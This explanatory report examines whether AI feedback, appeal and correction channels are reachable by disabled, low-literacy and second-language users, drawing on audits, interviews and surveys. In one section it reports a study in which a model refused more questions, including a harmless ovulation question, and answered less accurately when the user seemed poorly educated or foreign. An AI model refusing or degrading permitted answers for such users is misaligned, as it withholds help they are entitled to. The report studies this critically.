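# Whether feedback, appeal and correction channels for AI systems reach disabled and low-literacy users

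## What channels exist for correcting an AI system, and what does using one take?

People who use AI systems, or who are affected by decisions that software makes about them, can object in several ways. They can use a feedback channel, which is any means of rating an output or reporting a problem with it to the provider or an outside body, such as a tool for rating a chatbot's answer or reporting a harmful one. They can appeal, which means asking somebody to review and possibly reverse a decision about a particular person. They can also make a correction request, which asks a company or authority to correct false information about them.

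Disabled people, people who read with difficulty and people working in a second language have the same reasons to object to an AI system as anyone else, and sometimes more. Being able to object matters to them, and it also helps improve the systems, because a fault that only blind users encounter will probably remain if they can't report it. Few researchers have tested feedback controls with these users, so claims about access rest largely on inference from what the channels require and what surveys show about people's skills.

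### Four ways to object

Someone who asks a chatbot when the local pharmacy closes and gets the wrong time can press the thumbs-down under the answer, which sends a rating to the company that runs the chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company also stores the entire conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train models on it. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a similar arrangement, in which trained staff review the feedback and the company keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. So a person who pastes in a hospital letter and then complains about the chatbot's explanation of it sends the letter too. Neither company promises a reply. Disconnecting feedback from the account protects privacy, but it presumably also makes it hard to tell the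 user that the fault is fixed.

A rating can affect later models through a reward model. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, a study of ChatGPT's feedback features that draws on a survey of its users, outline the method. A language model generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a human would judge an answer it has not met before. In the usual version the reward model gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores yields a probability:

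P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, so they don't have to ask a person about every answer.

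A thumbs-down is cruder than a comparison because it rates one answer on its own. In 2023, users who regenerated a ChatGPT answer could also rate the new one as better, worse or the same. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used feedback flagging false ChatGPT answers, together with extra comparisons, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to make things up. At least some users' ratings have therefore shaped a model, though an individual user can't know whether theirs did.

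Reporting harm takes more work than rating an answer. A parent who finds that a chatbot has given a teenager instructions for starving herself wants somebody to act, not just to mark the answer as poor. In ChatGPT, the parent can use the same thumbs-down, then tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. There is also a web form. In *Report Content*, OpenAI asks for the address of the content and, if the reporter thinks it illegal, a detailed explanation that names the specific law where possible. Few parents could name the law, whatever their reading level. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information.

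The sender of that form should get an acknowledgement, but OpenAI promises little more. For people in the United Kingdom, OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing reports, with a follow-up only if the company needs more information or has something to add. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* commits the company to telling people who file reports whether it took enforcement action, but only "as appropriate".

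People can also report harm to outside bodies, but the existing ones are poorly suited to ordinary complaints. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, asks contributors for a specific event, a reason to think that the harm would not have happened in much the same way without the AI, and a source address. Contributors must first search the existing records for the same event. In California, a statute available on the legal database Counsel Stack lets any member of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, giving the date, a short plain statement and the reasons the incident qualifies. But the bar is extremely high. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists deaths or injuries from the theft of a model or from loss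 of control over one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass.

An appeal concerns one person's case. The Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, gives the example of a public body that uses an AI system and wrongly denies someone welfare benefits. The claimant would normally appeal to the body that made the decision, and then perhaps to a tribunal or court. They can expect a ruling, and money if it is favourable. According to the Council of Europe's *Transparency and Accountability*, the difficulty is that the claimant may be unable to learn how the system reached its result, either because the supplier keeps its workings secret or because only a specialist could understand them.

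Private companies also make automated decisions. If OpenAI closes a ChatGPT account by mistake, the user can appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI promises to reverse the closure if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI also warns that misusing the complaints process, for instance by sending "manifestly unfounded notices", may itself lead to action. That warning might reasonably deter someone who is unsure whether they have understood the form.

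Correction requests go to whoever holds or produces the false information. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained on behalf of a person whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. In a later and more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely described him as the convicted murderer of two of his sons, but gave his real home town and number of children. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian data protection authority states that he wrote to OpenAI and received a template answer. The falsehood later stopped appearing. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* entry, which reproduces the company's response, OpenAI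 said the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT that had since gained online search. The output therefore apparently changed because of a general upgrade rather than his request.

OpenAI now has a set procedure for removing personal data from answers, open to people without an account. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks applicants for links to the chats, precise reasons why the information is wrong, proof of identity and a contact address. Applicants must provide their own evidence because the company "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A representative may apply for someone else but may have to provide proof of legal authority, which could be a problem for the many disabled people who rely on a relative or friend without such proof. Approval is not certain, as OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* says the company will consider corrections based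 on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed 75,560 of them at least in part, about 99%, with an average response time under 72 hours. The count doesn't separate false statements in answers from changes to account details, such as a misspelt name, so it doesn't show how people in Holmen's position fare.

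### What a report has to get through

Whichever channel a person uses, the attempt succeeds only if it passes every one of these steps:

1. The person notices the error.
2. They know that a channel exists.
3. They find it.
4. They operate it.
5. They understand its questions and express the problem.
6. Whoever receives the report understands it.
7. Something changes.

Reporting channels can be hard to find, and the route differs by device. According to OpenAI's instructions, an iPhone user reports a conversation with a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) by tapping the GPT's name at the top of the screen, while an Android user opens a three-dot menu at the top right and a web user opens a similar menu. Someone who learned the route on one device, or whose helper knows only another, has to start again. ChatGPT Sites have no reporting option inside the product. Technically able people get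 lost too. In *Just trying to help report errors*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user posting as Toddd described looking for a form after an error message invited a report. There was no dedicated form, and the person who replied directed users to a support chat and agreed that the process was "more confusing than it should be". This is one anecdote about a fairly technical fault, but it illustrates how someone willing to report a problem can give up.

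Language can also be a barrier at the same point. A reader who chooses Malay for OpenAI's page *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* sees a notice in Malay that no translation exists yet, followed by the instructions in English.

Small losses at each step compound. Suppose, as an invented example, that sending a report takes five steps and 80% of the people who reach each step get past it. The reporting rate (the share of people who meet a problem and report it) is then 0.8 multiplied by itself five times, or 33%. If only 60% of another group get through operating the control and 60% through understanding the questions, with everything else unchanged, that group's reporting rate is 18%. Its members report problems little more than half as often as the first group, even though no single step stops all of them. The company sees only the reports that arrive, so it can't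 tell from them where other people stopped.

### The people concerned

WHO's *Disability* (2023) estimates that 1.3 billion people, 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. The figure includes many conditions that don't affect someone's ability to press a button, and WHO doesn't break it down by what people can do with a device, so it can't be used as a count of those who need special equipment or software to use a phone.

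The best source for comparing reading skills across countries is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gives to people aged 16 to 65. *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that 26% of adults on average scored at or below Level 1 in literacy in the 2023 round, which is under 226 points on a 500-point scale. The share ranged from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. The 17% at Level 1 can understand short texts and find a relevant link on a website when the cue is explicit and little else competes for attention. The other 9% can understand sentences and, mostly, short simple paragraphs. The tasks at their level contain no menus, links or tabs, which make up most of a feedback form.

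The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* puts 31% of adults in the low-skilled group, which includes anyone weak in either literacy or numeracy. These adults typically struggle to fill out basic forms. The figure for reading alone is 26%.

Second-language speakers are harder to count, and no worldwide figure is adequate. In the United States, 74.2 million people aged five and over, or 22.9%, spoke a language other than English at home in 2025, according to the official survey data in USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home*. Of these, 63.1% said they spoke English "very well", close to the 62% the Census Bureau reported for 2017 to 2021. The other 27 million or so are roughly one in twelve of everyone in that age group. These ratings cover only spoken English, and someone who talks easily with neighbours may still be unable to write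 a complaint.

Adding these percentages together would count many people more than once, because the groups overlap heavily. Migrants make up 38% of the weakest readers on average, and over 80% in Norway and Sweden, according to the OECD's *Navigating Life with Low Literacy and Numeracy*. Some of them read well in another language. In 2023 the survey added a short "doorstep" interview, in 43 languages, for people whose language barrier kept them out of the full test. The OECD placed nearly all of them at the bottom of the literacy scale, yet 31% had a post-secondary qualification or higher. Disability overlaps with these groups too. A deaf person whose first language is a sign language may read English as a second language, and an intellectual disability can affect reading directly.

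These groups of users overlap more than the barriers they face. For example, a blind lawyer and a sighted man who reads at Level 1 would struggle with different parts of the same thumbs-down form. The man recognizes the icon immediately but gets stuck on "Safety or Legal concern" and the empty text box. The lawyer could fill in the text box in a minute, but her screen reader doesn't announce the icon. Replacing words with pictures helps him but, if done carelessly, makes the form harder for her to use. A translated form would help neither of them, but it might be all that a newly arrived engineer who doesn't yet read the local language needs.

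### Screen readers, WCAG and conformance reports

The lawyer's software is a screen reader, the best-known kind of assistive technology (equipment or software that disabled people use to operate a device). It turns what is on the screen into speech or braille, working mainly from the code behind the screen. It looks up each element's name, type and state, and announces something like "Bad response, button, not pressed". If the developer drew the button as a thumb and gave it no name, she may hear only "button". She moves through the elements one by one, with keys on a computer or swipes on a phone, or jumps between headings and links. If pressing the button opens a form in a new panel, the code has to move her into the panel or announce it so that she knows the form is open.

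The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) turn such needs into testable criteria. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes them and sorts the criteria into three levels. Level A, the most basic, requires that every control have a name software can read and that everything work from a keyboard. Level AA adds further requirements, including a minimum contrast between text and background, and messages such as "Feedback sent" that a screen reader can announce without the user having to look for them. Level AAA is the strictest. Each level includes all the criteria of the levels below it. Laws and buyers usually require AA.

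That choice can leave out people who read poorly, because the criterion on reading level sits at AAA. It calls for a simpler version or other help wherever a text requires more than lower secondary schooling. A complaint form can therefore pass at AA and work flawlessly with the lawyer's screen reader, yet still be too hard for the man at Level 1 to read.

Buyers who want to know how accessible a product is usually ask for an accessibility conformance report. The supplier publishes this report, which lists whether the product supports, partially supports or does not support each criterion, with remarks. It is useful, but it is the supplier's own account and can be completed without ever watching a disabled person use the product. It also tends to describe the product as a whole. For example, a chatbot's report may list keyboard access as "partially supports" without specifying which part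 fails, which could be an obscure setting or the button for reporting harm.

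## Can people tell when the AI has got something wrong?

Users won't report an error they took for the truth, even if the chatbot's thumbs-down button works perfectly with every screen reader. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to mark doubtful chatbot answers, 81% of respondents said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, though 27% said this happened only rarely. These figures include only the errors people noticed, so someone who believed every wrong answer would have said they had come across none.

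To spot an error, a person needs something to compare the answer with. A blind person who asks an app to read a medicine label usually does so because they can't see the label, so they can't check the answer against it as a sighted person could.

### How blind people check

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people (one of them with low vision) in September and October 2023 about phone apps that describe photos and read text aloud. All 26 used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven had early access to Be My AI, which runs on GPT-4 and answers follow-up questions.

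Many of the errors they described came from page layout. One person's app read "10/01" on a work document as October 1st when it meant January 10th. Another person was trying to follow the recipe on a brownie box and heard nutrition facts in the middle of it. On forms, Seeing AI read out the text beside a checkbox without mentioning the box. The wrong date is probably the worst of these errors because it sounds plausible.

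The apps also did badly with other languages and cultures. One participant got nothing useful from Korean text. Another tried to read a Quran with Arabic and English side by side, but the app failed on the Arabic and missed the English. Seeing AI didn't recognise a product from a Mexican grocery, and it described an Apsara, a figure from Cambodian dance, on a T-shirt as an animal. The shirt's owner caught the T-shirt error because they knew they had no shirt with an animal on it.

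Participants did much of their checking against what they already knew. They first tried the apps in familiar places, such as a bar where Be My AI listed brands that the bar didn't sell. They used context to correct familiar misreadings, such as "dot corn" for "dot com". They also used touch and hearing. One person felt a package that an app had called a possible ice pop and recognised corn on the cob. Another asked Be My AI to read the extension number on their office phone, rang it, and reached the school counsellor. Comparing apps helped less when they disagreed, as when one identified a clock and the other a hat in the same photo. When the stakes were high, participants asked a sighted person they trusted.

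For some questions, none of these methods work. Participants avoided asking whether clothes had stains because the answers were often wrong and they had no good way to check them. They also couldn't always tell whether the AI had failed or their own photo was blurred or badly aimed, and people who blame their photo have little reason to report a problem with the app.

Participants disagreed about whether apps should show a confidence score. One, whose cat an app had identified as a rattlesnake, would have liked to know that the app's confidence was only 10%. Another thought a score would show when to find a human reader. A third objected that the app can't compare its reading with the original document, so its percentage would mean nothing. The app can't make that comparison, but its developer can test it on thousands of documents whose text is known and see whether readings marked "80%"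 are right 80% of the time. Other participants wanted the errors fixed rather than explained.

Many participants did want a way to argue with the result, as they would with a sighted helper. One told Be My AI that the extension number was wrong, received an apology, and felt they had improved the system. When another tried to correct a description of their white cane as a hiking pole, Be My AI kept calling it a hiking pole. Users can easily mistake a correction typed into a chat for a report to the company. The correction may change the next answer, but whether anyone at the company learns of it depends on what the company does with its chats. Opinions on formal feedback varied. One person suggested a short pop-up that users could skip, while a heavy user of Seeing AI said that a request after every scan would drive them crazy. A third said that writing feedback is work and that companies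 should pay for it.

The participants all lived in the United States, were recruited through the National Federation of the Blind, and used such apps at least weekly. Only one was over 65. Most of the tools predated today's models. Interviewees can't describe errors they missed, so while the study is good evidence of how blind people catch errors, it provides almost no evidence of how many they catch.

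### Better models and subtler errors

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues came closer to measuring that in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026). In late 2024 they gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. For two weeks, participants photographed whatever they liked, heard a one-sentence description and asked questions about it. After each use, they answered a short survey on how far they trusted the information. The researchers then compared the AI's output with the photos.

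Of the AI's first descriptions of the photos, 92% contained no false detail, but its answers to questions were less accurate. Participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, and 122 of the replies (22%) contained false information. For questions about text and graphics, 35% did. The errors included wrong cooking times, wrong addresses and mix-ups between 100 mg and 200 mg doses of medicine.

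Yet participants put only 26 of their 446 completed entries, about 6%, in the bottom two of five trust grades. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because one counts questions and the other counts entries, which may contain several questions. Some of the 150 middling grades may reflect errors that people noticed. Even so, the gap suggests that participants accepted many wrong answers as right. Participants typically gave low grades after acting on the answer at once or asking a sighted person. When one participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, the AI said no, but a friend standing nearby could see the mould. All the participants were experienced users, so beginners might well catch fewer errors.

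The same group had run an earlier diary study with an older captioning model, which described only 32% of scenes as a human would. Users were often sceptical of it, rating their trust at an average of 2.43 out of 4. GPT-4o averaged 3.76 out of 5. The scales differ, but it is reasonable to trust a more accurate tool more. That trust may also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Any cat owner would notice their cat being described as a rattlesnake, but hardly anyone would notice one wrong cooking time in an otherwise correct recipe. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but we can't infer from that what share of the remaining mistakes users notice.

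In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) gave 15 blind and low-vision people AI-generated descriptions of nine difficult images and up to four minutes per image to name anything false, speculative or a matter of opinion. Participants named an average of 0.53 claims per image with a single description, 2.24 with nine descriptions from three models, and 2.62 with a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. Across the experiment, they caught seven plainly false claims using single descriptions and 63 using the summaries.

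Part of that rise may come from the number of descriptions, since nine will usually contain more mistakes than one. Comparing them also can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. Still, the low figure for single descriptions is striking, because the researchers had asked people to look for faults, which few users do at home. People most often doubted a single description because it lacked detail, so a false description with plenty of detail would not raise that doubt.

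People seem best able to catch AI errors when they already know the subject. In interviews for *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and low-vision users generally couldn't check AI descriptions, but one caught a measurement error because they knew the field. People who can see the output can also miss its flaws. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes people new to chart-making who asked ChatGPT for charts and rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, although the charts contained 2.4 design flaws on average. Blind users probably face an additional disadvantage. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind users found fluent but wrong AI image descriptions more plausible than sighted evaluators did.

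There is less evidence on deaf users. Alharbi and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which deaf and hard-of-hearing users of sound-alert apps caught false alerts by asking hearing people they trusted. This doesn't help when the app misses a sound, such as a real doorbell, because there is no alert to ask about.

### Errors that only the user can recognise

Sometimes the user is the only person who can see that an answer is wrong. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants of their disabilities. Five had seen an assistant ignore a physical limitation they had already stated. One, who has muscular dystrophy and uses a power wheelchair, mentioned feeling unwell, and the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk. Another had told the assistant about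 their spinal muscular atrophy, which leaves them unable to stand, but it warned them not to stand up too quickly after taking a medicine. A third, who has a spinal cord injury at the neck, got exercises that required functioning wrists.

If an assistant advises a wheelchair user to take a walk, a reviewer who reads only that advice will probably see nothing wrong with it. The conversation sent with a thumbs-down might not help, because assistants can now remember facts from earlier chats. If the user mentioned the wheelchair last month, the conversation the reviewer sees may not mention it.

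Memory also produced the opposite fault. After one assistant learned that a user's caregivers prepare things for them, it began ending its reminders to drink water with advice to have a caregiver loosen the bottle cap. Another stored details about a participant's client as facts about the participant.

These people noticed the errors immediately but rarely acted on them outside the chat. Some corrected the assistant and moved on, and the person with the bottle caps gave up and scrolled past. None of the coping strategies that Taheri and colleagues list involves telling the company, although the interviews were about disclosure rather than feedback. Most participants were experienced with both technology and their own conditions, whereas somebody newly injured might not know which exercises to distrust. Four of the 12 reported no failures related to disability, and the sample is too small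 to show how common the problem is.

### Do some people get worse answers?

Unnoticed errors would matter more if the people least able to catch them also received more of them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether a model's answers depend on who seems to be asking. They took 1,000 school-type science questions and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, all multiple choice, and put a short personal profile before each one. Some profiles described highly educated people, others described people with little schooling, and some were written in imperfect English. They also asked every question without a profile.

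One of their experiments varied only education and country, keeping the wording and hobbies as similar as possible. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and questions | No profile | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
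| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

Claude 3 Opus lost about 26 points on science when the user was described as Iranian and poorly educated, but less than one point when the Iranian user was described as well educated. GPT-4's science score barely changed. Llama 3, a much smaller model, did worse on science with any profile, even an educated American's, so the extra text itself may have lowered its score. In a separate comparison, all three models did significantly worse on the misconception questions when the profile suggested a non-native speaker of English.

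Claude also refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when given no user profile. It declined to tell one such user when in the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, though it answered correctly for others. Users can see that they were refused but not that somebody else got an answer, so they have no reason to report unequal treatment.

The main weakness is the profiles, many of which the researchers invented with the help of a language model. They acknowledge that some are caricatures. Few people tell a chatbot that they had little schooling and like fishing, although a memory feature might supply similar facts. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the work in the proceedings of AAAI, a major AI conference, in March 2026, but the models they tested date from 2023 and 2024. No one seems to have published a direct repeat on current leading models.

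Newer research has looked at how people write rather than who they say they are. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (*Lost in Translation*, 2026) took real requests in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They then ran a sample of 5,000 versions through 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another AI score the answers from 1 to 5. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with an answer score 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, making a model ten times larger added about 0.21 points.

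The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they reproduced weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks for help with a complaint letter because their English is poor may therefore get a weaker letter, and their poor English makes this harder for them to notice. The effect is modest, no real second-language speakers took part, and the AI's scores agreed only moderately with human ones. Some of the loss in quality may also come from badly phrased requests that leave out information, which even a careful human helper would struggle to supply.

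Using a language other than English doesn't always make answers less accurate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5, showed no significant difference in accuracy between Persian and English versions of the same 433 questions. But exam questions are carefully worded and have fixed answers. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that generated responses in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Overall, there is decent evidence that clumsy English somewhat lowers the quality of answers. The evidence that models give people worse answers because they seem uneducated is strong for one model from 2024 but uncertain for today's models.

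### More errors and fewer reports

The number of reports a company receives from a group of users is a product:

reports = answers × share that are wrong × share of errors noticed × share of noticed errors reported

Suppose two hypothetical groups each receive 1,000 answers and report one in five of the errors they notice. In the first group, 10% of the answers are wrong and people notice half of the errors, so they notice 50 of the 100 errors and report 10. In the second group, 20% are wrong and people notice only a fifth of the errors, so they notice 40 of the 200 and report eight. The second group believes 160 wrong answers and the first believes 50, yet a company that judges by complaints would conclude that it serves the second group slightly better.

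This reversal happens only if the share of errors noticed drops far enough. If errors double, that share must drop by more than half for reports to fall. With a smaller drop, the second group would send more reports than the first, but still too few for the number of errors it meets. The kind of error also matters, since a nonsensical answer is easier to catch than one with a single wrong digit.

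Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues come closest to measuring both how often the AI is wrong and whether users notice, because they recorded errors and trust for the same people. But they had no sighted comparison group, and a low trust rating is only a rough sign that someone noticed an error. For people with little schooling or limited English, AI errors and the ability to notice them have not been measured together. Poole-Dayan and colleagues write that such users are the least able to identify misinformation, which is plausible, but they tested models, not people, as did Zhou and colleagues. To measure both, researchers would have to give fluent and less fluent readers the same tasks, check the answers each person received for errors, and ask which ones they doubted.

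## Can people who use assistive technology operate the feedback controls?

To report an error, a user has to operate the feedback control. A sighted person with a mouse can press a thumbs-down button in about a second. For someone who uses a screen reader, speech input or a switch (one or more large buttons that replace the keyboard and mouse), the effort depends mostly on how the developer built the page.

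Direct evidence about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons is scarce and old. Two checks of ChatGPT in 2023 found that these buttons had no names for a screen reader to read out. More recent audits cover nearby controls in the same chatbots, such as the copy button, but none tested rating an answer. They suggest that an experienced blind user can probably send a rating in most leading chatbots today, though with much more effort and guesswork than a sighted user. This inference is weaker for the comment form that opens after a thumbs-down.

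### Rating an answer with a screen reader

Suppose the blind lawyer from the earlier example asks a chatbot to summarise a court ruling. She knows the case, and the summary has the wrong side winning. To press thumbs-down and explain why, she needs the page to do the following:

| Her step | What the page must do | Main WCAG criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the answer is complete | Announce it wherever she is on the page | 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) |
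| Reach the thumbs | Let her get there by keyboard, in a sensible order | 2.1.1 Keyboard (A), 2.4.3 Focus Order (A) |
| Know what each button does, and to which answer | Give the buttons clear names and a context | 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value (A), 2.4.6 Headings and Labels (AA) |
| Open the form | Move her into it | 2.4.3 Focus Order (A) |
| Fill it in | Label every field and describe any mistake in text | 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions (A), 3.3.1 Error Identification (A) |
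| Hear that it was sent | Announce the confirmation | 4.1.3 Status Messages (AA) |

*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna, 2025) is the most useful audit for these steps. Three blind and two sighted accessibility experts examined ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and the AI search tool Perplexity. The blind experts had each used screen readers for more than 20 years. All five experts wrote a prompt, read the answer, asked for more detail and then copied an answer for use in another document, but they didn't rate any answers.

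A chatbot's answer usually appears a few words at a time. Sighted readers can see when it stops, but screen reader users need an announcement. Developers usually provide one with a live region, a part of the page whose changes the screen reader reads out wherever the user is. The four chatbots announced their answers differently. With ChatGPT, the experts heard that a response was on its way and then heard the finished answer. The screen reader also read out Copilot's answer, but only after a silence in which users couldn't tell whether anything was happening. With Gemini, they heard "Gemini has responded" and had to find the answer themselves. With Perplexity, they heard an occasional "Pending" and also had to find the answer.

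Later observations are less encouraging. On 3 March 2026, wiscer (2026), in *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai*, reported that NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, announced nothing when Claude finished an answer. wiscer's *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Gemini* (2026) describes the same problem four days later. Google may have changed something since the 2025 audit, or the results may differ because Leporini and colleagues' experts used a different screen reader, the commercial product JAWS. wiscer is a single tester who develops a browser extension to fix these problems, and so has some interest in finding them.

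Anouk Radix, a blind NVDA user, replied to wiscer's claude.ai post with a different complaint. NVDA kept reading out fragments of the answer as they arrived, so Radix had written a script that silences the fragments and announces the finished answer once. The two accounts conflict over whether Claude's answers are in a live region. In both, though, the user gets no clear signal that the answer is complete and may judge it before it is finished.

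Such a silence doesn't necessarily violate the criterion on status messages, which requires that assistive technology can pick up the messages a page presents but doesn't require the page to create one. If the text just stops growing, an auditor could reasonably decide that there was no message to announce.

Users should be able to reach the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in most cases. In all four chatbots, Leporini and colleagues could reach every menu, button and field with the Tab key and activate it with Enter. But returning to an answer after hearing it took many keystrokes. Headings make this quicker. ChatGPT and Copilot had headings such as "You said" above each turn, and Gemini's headings contained the text of each question, which made it easier to find the right place. Perplexity had no headings, so one expert had to search the page for the word "Response".

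Feedback buttons on earlier answers take more key presses to reach as the conversation grows. Suppose every answer ends with a row of five buttons and the thumbs-down is the third. A user who jumps backwards from the text box one button at a time reaches the latest thumbs-down in three presses and the one four answers earlier in 23.

Some buttons stay hidden until a mouse pointer rests near them. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026), which sorts users' complaints about AI coding tools, found buttons like this in its largest group, 262 reports about screen readers and other assistive technology. The same group includes a user of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, who couldn't tell when an answer was finished. Because these are complaints rather than tests, they don't show how common either fault is, but they do show that neither is limited to one company's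 website.

A button can also be reachable and still do the wrong thing. In a July 2026 forum post, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, Darren12 (2026) reported that pressing Enter on "Deep Research" in a ChatGPT menu often switched on the microphone instead. Another NVDA user found that Enter did nothing or activated a different item. Simulating a mouse click worked for some people, but a beginner wouldn't know to try it. Nobody in the thread mentioned the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but if they misfired in the same way, a user could praise an answer they meant to reject.

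### Which thumb, and which answer?

*ShatGPT*, a blog post from May 2023, reports that the screen reader JAWS announced the three icons under a ChatGPT answer as "unlabelled button 1, unlabelled button 2, unlabelled button 3". The icons were copy, thumbs up and thumbs down. A blind user could tell thumbs up from thumbs down only with sighted help or by trial and error. The pale grey icons were also hard for people with low vision to see, because their contrast with the background was only 2.1:1, below the 3:1 that WCAG requires.

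Seven months later, Michigan State University's *Addressing ChatGPT Accessibility Challenges* (2023) reported that the voting icons still lacked descriptive labels. The university suggested that staff consider not requiring people to use the icons. This was sensible because it spared students a task they could not do, but it also meant that OpenAI would hear less from the students who had trouble with its product.

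When the same button appears under every answer, users need to know which answer it belongs to as well as what it does. By 2025 each chatbot's Copy button had a name, but Leporini and colleagues found that none of the names indicated which answer the button would copy, so users had to explore the surrounding text to find out. In Gemini they first had to find the button inside a "More options" menu. If the thumbs follow the same pattern, the lawyer hears "Bad response, button" repeatedly as she moves up the page, without hearing which answer each button rates.

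For a screen reader user, rating the wrong answer is worse than copying it, because she will notice a copying mistake when she pastes the text but may never discover a rating mistake. The company then receives a complaint about a good answer and none about the bad one, which is less useful than no feedback. Developers could avoid this by adding a few words to the button's name that only a screen reader would read, as in "Bad response to question 3".

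### Opening, filling in and sending the form

After a thumbs-down, a chatbot may open a small form with preset reasons and a text box. None of these audits examined how a screen reader user would complete this form, but they did test other pop-ups in the same products.

In December 2023, Michigan State University found that ChatGPT's window for custom instructions placed users on its "Ok" button without indicating that there was text above it. Some windows also had close buttons without names. In 2026, wiscer opened Claude's list of keyboard shortcuts and heard nothing. The screen reader NVDA stayed outside the window, and searching for the window found only its heading, so people who depend on the keyboard couldn't read the list. wiscer found that Gemini's dialogs also opened without an announcement. If a feedback form behaved like this, the lawyer would press thumbs-down, hear nothing,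 and reasonably conclude either that her rating had gone through or that the button was broken. Either way, she wouldn't write the comment explaining that the wrong side had won.

Blind users may also miss the confirmation that their feedback was sent. Websites often show "Thanks for your feedback" in a corner for only a few seconds. If the screen reader doesn't announce the message, it may disappear before the user finds it, and they won't know whether to send the report again.

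Accessible feedback controls are not hard to build. *Touching or Chatting* (2026), a study of how blind people learn about charts, describes a chat page that the researchers built and refined with a blind co-author. Hidden live regions announce "AI is thinking" and then read out the answer. The user's messages and the assistant's have different heading levels, and every control has a name. The page also keeps keyboard users in their place as new text arrives. It has no rating form, but a form would need the same techniques.

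People disagree about how much the big chatbots have improved. Faulkner (2025), in *AI effluential*, rechecked ChatGPT in August 2025 and saw "no substantive improvement". He listed failures of five WCAG criteria, including a message box without a name and a list of suggestions in which keyboard users could select only the first. He didn't examine the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. His verdict seems too harsh, because Michigan State University found in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers weren't announced, and by 2025 Leporini and colleagues found that they were. Blind and low-vision users interviewed for *More Than Just Access* also said that accessibility had improved significantly, though one could hear an answer in JAWS but couldn't find it on the page to copy it. Improvements may not last through a redesign. Darren12 said that the menu that misfired in July 2026 had worked before.

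### What suppliers report about their own products

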